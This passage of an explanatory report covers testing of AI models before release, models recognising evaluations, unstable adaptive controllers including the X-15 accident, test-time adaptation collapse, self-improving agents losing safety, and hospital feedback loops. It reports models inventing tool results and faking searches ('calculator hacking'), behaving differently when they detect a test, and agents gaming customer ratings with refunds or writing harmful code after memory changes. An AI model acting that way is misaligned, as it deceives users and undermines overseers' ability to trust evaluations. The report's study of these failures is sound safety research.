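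1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut off each conversation after the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that turn up to the list of known kinds.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader, count how often each kind occurs, and record the rates as forecasts.
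5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the forecasts cover only the remaining traffic. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were mainly deceptive or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

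For nine of the content categories, OpenAI also had scores from its "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods were tested on predicting whether a category would become more or less common in the next release. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so the scores gave no direction. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

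A simpler baseline, which predicts that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on the average score the team had chosen in advance. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, which favours the no-change forecast. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer can't use this before release because it doesn't yet know which rates will change that much.

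The simulation's accuracy varied widely by category, which the average does not show. GPT-5.2 misreported or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. For made-up facts, the simulation forecast 127, but the real rate rose from 268 to 322, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

The largest forecasting error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search of step 3 found it in a retrospective trial. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the predicted rate.

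Williams and colleagues could trace the sources of such errors because they were able to rerun the simulation after release. The original forecast came from GPT-5.4's replies to conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2. Call its rate F. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release, still in the simulator, which gives a rate S. If R is the real rate, then

R / F = (R / S) × (S / F).

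The factor R/S compares the same model on the same kind of conversations inside and outside the simulator, so it measures how unfaithful the test environment was. The factor S/F compares different conversations with the model and simulator fixed, so it measures the effect of changed inputs, including the earlier model's replies already in a conversation.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed inputs can therefore account for a factor of at most about 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. This design gives better evidence of cause than the hospital comparisons because each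 step changes one part of the setting. However, the simulator differed from the real service in several ways, and the design cannot isolate which of them was at fault.

The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the team repeated the exercise with older inputs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Rates also changed while a release was in service, and for the median category this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next. OpenAI had been adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes among users may not have been the only cause.

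Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and programs outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. In a trial on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

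Simulations still miss rare events. For example, a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A hospital's alert model receives the same kind of record in a test as on the ward, but a language model's test prompts often look like tests, with an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The tested model can itself act as the classifier that distinguishes test from use. If it also behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test measures behaviour that may never occur in use. Reweighting can't correct this, because no real prompts resemble the ones that are recognisable as tests.

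A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so recognition and behaviour need separate evidence. To measure recognition, researchers show a model transcripts and ask which are tests. When Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, it identified 99 to 100% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

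In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models such questions about a pool of 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

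The group also found a flaw in this kind of measurement. About 11% of the variation in the answers on real transcripts depended on which model had written the transcripts, and the effect persisted after the researchers regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. OpenAI's simulation used conversations with close relatives of the new model, but an outside auditor who tested another company's model on ChatGPT conversations might find that they look less natural to that model.

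Smaller open models are worse at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of the 37 it tested did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people on the same kind of task. Training to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Much of the apparent awareness was sensitivity to format. On prompts where some tests looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like exam questions, the best score fell to 0.622, and one Gemma model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so comparing 0.714 with the other study's 0.89 gives only a rough guide to the difference between the models.

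To test whether models *act* on such cues, researchers have to keep the task the same and change the cue. Nayan and colleagues gave a small version of DeepSeek-R1 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the situation was real or hypothetical. It flatly refused 16.5% of the real requests and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Ambiguous answers accounted for most of the difference, and the share of requests it clearly carried out hardly changed.

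They then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Adding a note that a grader would assess the answer cut this to 13.2%, and adding a note that the situation was real cut it to 12.2%. If models behaved better whenever they thought someone was testing them, the second note should have raised compliance. Only the framing differed between versions of a request, so the experiment does show that framing changes behaviour, but "hypothetical" and "real" are not the cues that reveal an actual test. The number of significant effects also depended on the grading method. A language-model judge found 21 among 140 combinations of model and framing, while a keyword search found one.

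More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers added a pattern to the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushed it towards treating its input as a test. The success rate of harmful requests rose by up to 7.5 percentage points, and a push towards "real use" lowered it by a similar amount. Random patterns of the same strength had no such effect. The internal signal therefore influences behaviour in this model, but in the opposite direction from the usual worry that models behave better in tests.

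A high recognition score does not predict a large change in behaviour either. Among the open models, those best at recognising tests were the least swayed by the framing of harmful requests. The rank correlation was −0.79, and it remained almost as strong after the researchers controlled for model size. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and they regard their scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, though this limit holds only if the models answer honestly.

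A model's written reasoning gives evidence of what it notices without being asked. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. An automated monitor classified these thoughts as influencing the model's decisions more often in the tests than in simulated conversations. This suggests that recognizing a test affects the model's decisions, but the classification relied on the model's stated reasons, and nobody had removed the signs of a test to see whether the decisions changed.

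Newer models tend to recognise tests better, which makes comparisons between versions harder to interpret. If a new model scores about the same as its predecessor on alignment tests but recognises more of them as tests, evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone whether the two are equally safe or whether the newer one is less safe in use and behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

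Tests of ability can mislead even when no model changes its behaviour to suit them. Suppose two models tie on a benchmark of fixed-answer questions, but when a research group gives both models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand, one does much better.

Both comparisons use the same models, but the tasks and the grading method differ. The group's work may require original ideas and a sense of which findings matter. Questions with fixed answers can fail to measure these skills, so models that differ in these skills could still tie. The staff may also prefer one model's writing style. To separate the two explanations, the group would have to grade the same tasks in more than one way. Even then, the other model might do better on another employer's tasks.

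Replacing the human graders with language models would make such a test cheaper but could add a new bias, because language models tend to rate their own output higher than other output.

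## How adaptation can make a system less robust

Designers add an update rule to keep a system working as conditions change. But the rule can also move the system from good settings to bad ones through a series of changes that each look like an improvement. Engineers first saw this problem in machines that tune their own controls, and it has since appeared in neural networks and agents.

### Controllers that tune themselves

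A controller compares what a machine is doing with what it should be doing and applies a correction. The *gain* is the size of the correction for each unit of error. Aircraft need different gains at different speeds and heights, partly because a control surface has little effect in thin air. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes how this need led engineers in the 1950s to develop controllers that adjust themselves in flight. One early method, the MIT rule, moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the error, much as training does in a neural network. Controllers that used the rule could become unstable, so researchers in the 1960s and 1970s devised new rules and proved them stable.

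The proofs assumed that the designer knew the form of the machine's equations but not the numbers in them. Real machines also have *unmodelled dynamics*, responses that the designer's equations leave out, such as a short lag in a motor. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed that such an omission can make a supposedly stable controller unstable. They simulated a simple machine with a fast lag that the controller's design ignored, and tried various commands and disturbances.

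In one run, the controller had to hold the output at zero against a constant disturbance of 3 units. The equations are simple enough to follow the gain g by hand. The output y soon settles at

y = 3 / (1 + 2g),

and the update rule raises g at the rate y². A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. A higher gain brings y closer to zero but never all the way, so the rise does not stop. Without the lag this would be harmless, because the simplified machine is stable at any positive gain. With the lag, corrections arrive late, and once g passes about 17 they make the error grow. From a starting gain of 0.65, the drift takes about 800 seconds to reach that point. After 400 seconds the output is within 0.11 of its target, compared with 1.3 at the start, so an engineer who watched only the output would conclude that the adaptation was working.

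A weaker disturbance only delays the failure. Halving the disturbance makes the drift take about four times as long, because the drift rate depends on the square of the disturbance's size. Rohrs and colleagues found this kind of drift with oscillating disturbances too, at every frequency they tried. They also found that a command oscillating at 16.1 radians per second caused instability more quickly, within 20 seconds. At this frequency, the simulated machine responds half a cycle late, so each correction adds to the error it should remove. A slightly larger command at 8 radians per second did not make the system unstable.

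The group advised engineers to use these controllers only with "safety nets", such as a switch to a backup controller that is known to be stable. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström applied the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". He suggested turning adaptation off, or adding small test movements, whenever the command varies too little to reveal the machine's true parameters.

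A later remedy limits how far the parameters can move. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) use projection, which slows the gain as it approaches a preset limit and stops it there. They prove that the error then stays bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the 1985 example. In the run above, a limit of 10 would stop the drift well short of 17. Adaptation reduces how much the designer needs to know beforehand, but to set this limit the designer still has to know that the right gain is below 10 and that the real machine is stable at 10.

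### The X-15 accident

One of the three X-15 rocket aircraft, which the United States flew between 1959 and 1968, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. Over 65 flights, the aircraft responded in nearly the same way under almost all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* reports that pilots generally rated this aircraft equal to or above the two fixed-gain X-15s. But NASA also found that stray inputs could cut the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes went past its critical value and made the aircraft's motion diverge.

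On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) report in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that it was the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system, and for nearly three minutes Adams had no reliable control. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

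Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the loads from the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also blame people and procedures. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and ground staff did not abort the flight despite clear signs of malfunction. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. The controller's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known.

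Dydek and colleagues later simulated the flight with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 could not recover, but a modern adaptive controller that allowed for the limits of the control surfaces completed the manoeuvre. This suggests that the fault lay in the MH-96's design rather than in adaptation as such. However, the 80% loss was an assumption, and the simulation did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. NASA did not abandon adaptive control, and according to its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

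### Learning from unlabelled inputs

*Test-time adaptation* changes a neural network during use, without labels. A common form is entropy minimisation. Entropy measures uncertainty: with two possible answers, it is zero when the model gives one of them a probability of 100% and highest when it gives each 50%. The procedure, which *REALM* (2023) sets out in general form, runs as follows:

1. A batch of unlabelled inputs arrives.
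2. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer.
3. The update rule calculates the average entropy of the batch.
4. It moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this average.
5. The changed model handles the next batch.

Step 4 in effect treats the model's more likely answer as the correct one. If the model gives a patient a 70% chance of being a routine case, the update tends to raise that figure whether or not the patient is ill. This can help when most of the model's answers are right. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends such methods.

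Suppose the hospital's alert model adapted in this way. In a batch of ten patients, it rates eight as 70% likely to be routine and two as 70% likely to be dangerously ill. Assume for simplicity that each update shifts the log-odds of all ten patients by the same amount. Each prediction pushes the shift towards the answer the model already favours for that patient. These pushes are equally strong at first, so the eight outweigh the two. With a step size of 1 and similar batches to follow, both alerts disappear at the seventh update. From then on, all ten predictions push in the same direction, and the model's confidence that everyone is routine climbs towards 100%. Average entropy approaches zero, the best possible result under the update rule, but the model misses every patient who is ill.

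This outcome is called *collapse*. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) describes models that come to predict a single class for every input. Causes include skewed classes, as in the example, small batches and mixed shifts. Skewed classes are normal in a hospital where most patients are routine. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values by the mean and spread of the current batch. A small batch gives poor estimates of both. If half of a batch comes from a dark scanner and half from a bright one, the mean falls between the two and suits neither. The badly scaled values lead to wrong answers, which the next update reinforces.

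Larger batches help only up to a point. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tested batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 on photographs with a mix of 15 kinds of artificial damage. Accuracy generally rose with batch size, but it stayed below the average accuracy from adapting to each kind of damage separately. At one level of damage, the largest batches did worse, probably because the model made too few updates. The paper recommends networks with other kinds of normalisation.

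*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to how a shift changes the network's internal representation of its inputs, in which inputs of the same class normally form a cluster. When a shift makes clusters merge, entropy minimisation treats the merged cluster as one dominant class and compresses it further. The proposed remedy balances how much each predicted class contributes to the update. In the ward example, a simple version would give the eight routine predictions and the two ill ones equal total weight, so their pushes would cancel and the alerts would continue. In experiments on medical and ordinary images, the remedy prevented collapse in every setting and performed about as well as the best existing methods or better.

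The remedy relies on a good estimate of how often the model predicts each class. This estimate can fail when class frequencies shift unevenly or when batches are very small relative to the number of classes. The same conditions also make collapse more likely. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests a different method under these conditions. It reports gains over the previous best adaptive method, on benchmark images, of 3.9% with skewed classes and 8.3% with single-image batches.

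### Forgetting old cases

Correct labels stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes, but they don't prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses an old ability as it learns a new one. The model uses the same parameters for many kinds of input, so training on new cases can change them in ways that make it worse on old ones. If each monthly version of the alert model starts from the last one and is trained only on recent records, the summer training data will include few influenza patients. By winter the model may handle these patients worse than it did the year before, and a test on August's patients would not reveal this.

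The makers can restrain the changes, but the model then learns less from new data. Researchers call this the trade-off between *stability* and *plasticity*. A model with one parameter θ is enough to show it. Let the error on old cases be θ² and the error on new ones (1 − θ)². Training on new cases alone moves θ from 0 to 1, which removes the new error but raises the old one from 0 to 1. If the maker adds a penalty of λθ² for moving away from the old value, training stops at

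θ = 1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, both errors are 0.25. With λ = 9, the old error is 0.01 but the new one is 0.81. No choice of λ brings both to zero. Developers can also mix old cases into the new training data, but this also forces a compromise if the two sets conflict.

Penalties of this kind appear in several fields. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* mentions a test-time method that adds such a penalty to entropy minimisation to prevent forgetting. Annaswamy and Fradkov liken these penalties in machine learning to the changes control engineers made to their update rules after the instabilities of the early 1980s.

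A model may forget a safety behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports this in SEAgent, an agent that learns to use a computer by practising on tasks built around its own recent failures. Before this training, SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

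Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise without an attacker as an agent improves itself. They looked for them in agents that retrain their language model, store memories, build tools or rearrange their own workflow.

To study retraining, the researchers compared models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. After training, all the models gave fewer safe responses on standard safety tests, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers also tested two models every ten steps during 200 steps of training. Safety declined gradually, so no single update would have stood out. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before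 self-training.

To test the effect of memory, the researchers used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down reusable strategies. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, first without these notes and then with them. Its parameters were the same in both tests, but refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

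In the workflow experiment, an automated search ran for 20 rounds to find the arrangement of steps that scored best on ordinary coding problems. The winning workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them. The combining step could select a detailed harmful program over a crude one, even though the design looked harmless. The table shows the results of both experiments, including those with a cautionary instruction added.

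| Response to requests for harmful code | Before | After adaptation | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Instructing the memory agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently restored just over a quarter of the lost refusals. The comparison does not by itself show whether the content of the notes caused the loss, because adding any long text about coding might also make a model less likely to refuse.

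A separate experiment shows more about how the content of memory affects behavior. The researchers wrote 40 histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which certain actions had earned good feedback. They gave these histories to seven leading models, then made a new request for which the rewarded action was wrong. None of the models acted unsafely without the histories, but with the histories they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. An instruction like the one above reduced this to 51.4%. In one unsafe response, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

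Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent would have passed a safety test at round 50, because its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings.

In the tool experiments, agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of trials. The agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in public software. The best of six models refused it 7.3% of the time, and instructing it to check for danger beforehand raised this to 69%. These results show that the agents failed to spot danger, but not that they had been safer before.

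These experiments show that self-improvement can weaken safety without an attacker, but they don't estimate how often this happens to agents in ordinary use. All of them took place in simulated or hand-built settings that the researchers designed to expose failures, and a language model judged what was unsafe for many of the results. The experiments used models from 2024 and 2025.

### When adapting is safer than staying locked

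A locked system is not safe by default, because its performance also declines when conditions change. The breast-screening system that tripled its recalls after a scanner update was fixed, and in the invented regional unit the unchanged alert model's error rate rises from 3.8% to 11%. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, a 2019 simulation study of a hypersonic vehicle, the fixed controller and a standard adaptive one both gave unacceptable responses. An adaptive controller designed around the limits of the control surfaces followed its commands.

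A fair comparison also needs a well-chosen fixed system. *Online ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps* (Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of drones that scare birds away from crops and share a charger. The researchers retrained a neural network between runs to predict how long each drone would wait to charge. With 12 drones, birds damaged 24% of the crop when the drones used the network, 32% when they assumed no wait, and 81% when they assumed a wait of 100 time steps. But when the researchers tried other constants, a fixed guess of about 35 steps did roughly as well as the network.

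Whether to adapt then depends on how much a good update helps, how much a bad one hurts and how likely each is. Suppose that a good update would cut the error rate in the regional unit from 11% to 6%, while a bad one would raise it to 30%. If q is the chance of a bad update, adapting lowers the expected error rate when

(1 − q) × 5 > q × 19,

which means that q must be below 21%. If a test catches half of the bad updates and keeps the old version in service, q can be as high as 34%. The calculation counts all errors as equally harmful, so a maker who worries most about missed emergencies would need a lower limit.

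Adapting is therefore more likely to be safer when conditions vary too widely for any fixed setting, as in the X-15's re-entry from space, and when the system gets prompt and reliable feedback. Limits on the parameters and a tested backup reduce the harm from a bad update. Staying locked is safer when conditions are steady, or when the only feedback is the model's own confidence or a rating that the wrong behaviour can raise. For the alert model, this favours refitting on confirmed outcomes over adjusting to each day's unlabelled records. The refit would keep old cases in the training data, and last month's version would be ready to return to service.

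## When a system changes the data it learns from

The alert model affects even the confirmed outcomes it learns from. Nurses act on its alerts, and their actions change what happens to patients and what next month's records contain. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data that it later learns from or that people later use to judge it.

### Performative prediction

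In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a general mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their framework, each model θ has its own data distribution, D(θ), which arises when people act on that model's predictions. Retraining fits each new model to data that its predecessor helped to produce. The crop-guarding drones of Töpfer and colleagues had such a loop, because each new network learned from waiting times that arose while the drones followed the previous network.

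A single number is enough to show what can happen. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that a video's quality is worth 10 minutes of watching, and that each predicted minute adds another e minutes through promotion. Each time the site refits its model,

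next estimate = 10 + e × last estimate.

Starting from 0, the estimates go 10, 15, 17.5 and approach 20 when e is 0.5. When e is 1.2, they go 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing.

Retraining changes nothing at 20 minutes, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would do better on the data it produces. The stable point here is 10 / (1 − e), and each retraining multiplies the estimate's distance from this point by e, so retraining converges from any starting estimate if e is between −1 and 1. If e is 1.2, the stable point is −50 minutes, which is meaningless, and each retraining moves the estimate further from it.

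The general condition for convergence is

ε < γ / β.

The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. The other two quantities describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises: γ is its minimum curvature, and β is the most its slope can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. For squared error on the video site, γ and β are both 2 and the sensitivity is the size of e, so the condition again requires e to be between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if γ is not positive, β is not finite, or the sensitivity is too high. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Traffic forecasts can have a similar effect, because drivers may choose a road that is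 forecast to be clear and congest it.

Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is not always the best one, using a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%, retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which exactly matches the true chance and gives an average squared error of 0.188. Predicting 83% would raise the true chance to 77% and cut the error to 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The best prediction is therefore higher than the true chance, and retraining would pull it back towards 75%.

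When the feedback is weak and the loss is well-behaved, the stable and best models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can also be far apart, and develops methods that look for the best model directly. "Best" only means the lowest error for whoever makes the predictions. A bank could make its forecasts more accurate by charging some customers so much that they were almost certain to default. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gives a similar warning about medicine, where a model that maximises accuracy may prescribe too much or too little care.

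Hardt shows that a penalty on large estimates can keep them from diverging. With a penalty of weight δ, the next estimate is (10 + e × last) / (1 + δ), which converges if e is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With e at 1.2 and δ at 0.5, the estimates start at 6.7, 12 and 16.3 and approach 33.3. This is a poor forecast, since people shown a video with that prediction would watch for 50 minutes. But a video worth 20 minutes would settle at 66.7, so the site would still rank the two correctly. If promotion helps some videos more than others, the ranking can be wrong too.

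The site can also measure e from three successive models. In the runaway case, the estimate rose by 12 and then by 14.4, so e = 14.4 / 12 = 1.2. This works only if the videos' quality and the effect of promotion stay the same throughout.

### When a correct alert looks like a mistake

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes *self-fulfilling* loops, in which decisions confirm the prediction, from *self-negating* ones, in which people prevent the predicted outcome. A good hospital alert is meant to be self-negating. The crude pulse alert from earlier went off for 135 of 1,000 patients, including 40 of the 50 who were dangerously ill. Suppose all 50 would become critical without early treatment, and nurses now treat the 40 flagged patients early. Suppose also that the records count a patient as ill only if the illness becomes critical.

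| Per 1,000 patients | No early treatment | Treatment averts 20 cases | Treatment averts 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Recorded critical cases | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Alerts recorded as right | 40 (30%) | 20 (15%) | 0 (0%) |
| Recorded cases caught | 80% | 67% | 0% |

The alert flags the same patients in every column, but its measured performance gets worse as it helps more of them. A model trained on the last column would learn that a fast pulse is *safer* than a slow one. If that model stopped raising alerts for a fast pulse, these patients would become critically ill again, and a version trained on that month's records would start raising those alerts again.

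Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with intensive-care patients' records. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths. When the model correctly predicted a death in the next period, they sometimes changed the outcome to survival, as if doctors had acted on the warning. They then retrained the model. They set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

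When only 5% of the correct predictions averted a death, one retraining cut the model's specificity from 44% to 27%. Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Results varied a good deal between retrainings, so the averages over all of them are more informative. Average specificity was 60% with no averted deaths, 48% when 5% of correct predictions averted a death, and 41% when half did, so most of the decline had already occurred at 5%. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated safe would die because staff neglected them, so averted deaths may not explain the whole decline.

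The researchers tried two remedies. One gave the model information about which patients had received care because of a prediction, and the other left those patients out of the training data. Both helped, but neither fully restored specificity. The published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), concludes that no single way of updating seems to work in every setting. It also found that using one model can damage the training data for a later one. A model for predicting deaths lost 8 to 15% of its specificity when its training data came from a period in which doctors were already using a model for kidney injury.

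A self-fulfilling loop has the opposite effect on the records. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The doctors trust the model and give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the record. The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care patients by changing the label to "died" after each false alarm that the doctors trusted. When the doctors trusted every alarm, the false alarm rate of a simple model started at 20% and rose with each update, while its AUROC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but its cut-off had moved, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

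The loop can also make updating a model worse than leaving it alone. Adam and colleagues found that a model updated every year did better than one never updated when there was no loop, but worse when there was. Refitting on the past year's data alone was among the worst methods. Keeping all the old data slowed the decline, and so did having doctors who trusted the model less. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case because they assume that every false alarm doctors trust ends in a death. Their most effective remedy was to drop every new patient the model had flagged, which worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. A similar remedy was less successful in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, so a maker needs to know which kind of loop it has before choosing a remedy.

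Once a model's use has changed the labels in its data, retraining on those labels can make it worse, and testing against them can make it seem worse than it is. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, isolated the second effect by keeping a model fixed and changing only the interventions and outcomes in the records. The model's measured AUROC fell substantially although its predictions had not changed. In a further simulation, alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, and the share of alerts that appeared to be right was then about 65% below its true value. A hospital that relied on such figures might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

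Their correction adds the averted cases back. In the middle column of the table, 20 of the 135 alerts appear to be right. If other evidence shows that the alerts avert 20 cases per 1,000 patients, the true figure is 40 of 135, the same as before the alert was introduced. The hospital therefore needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and that estimate relies on the untestable assumption that treated and untreated patients do not differ in any unrecorded way. The method also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient, which rules out the Epic sepsis model because it recalculates its score several times an hour. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would give cleaner data, but it might put those patients at risk.

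These simulations show that the loops can do harm, but not how much harm they do in practice. The researchers had to choose how often doctors act on a prediction and how often the action works, and hospitals rarely know either figure in advance.

### Cursor's live training

A software company can go through such a loop several times a day. Cursor makes a programming tool and trains its coding model, Composer, on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the method. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score, or *reward*. Each cycle has four steps:

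1. Collect billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Convert the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust the model's parameters.
4. Run a set of tests, and release the new version if nothing has become significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours. It is kept short so that nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps users.

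Cursor checked the results with A/B tests, which give groups of users different versions and compare how they respond. For Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The company gives no margins of error. The first two measures are also probably close to the rewards, which makes them weak evidence about anything the rewards leave out.

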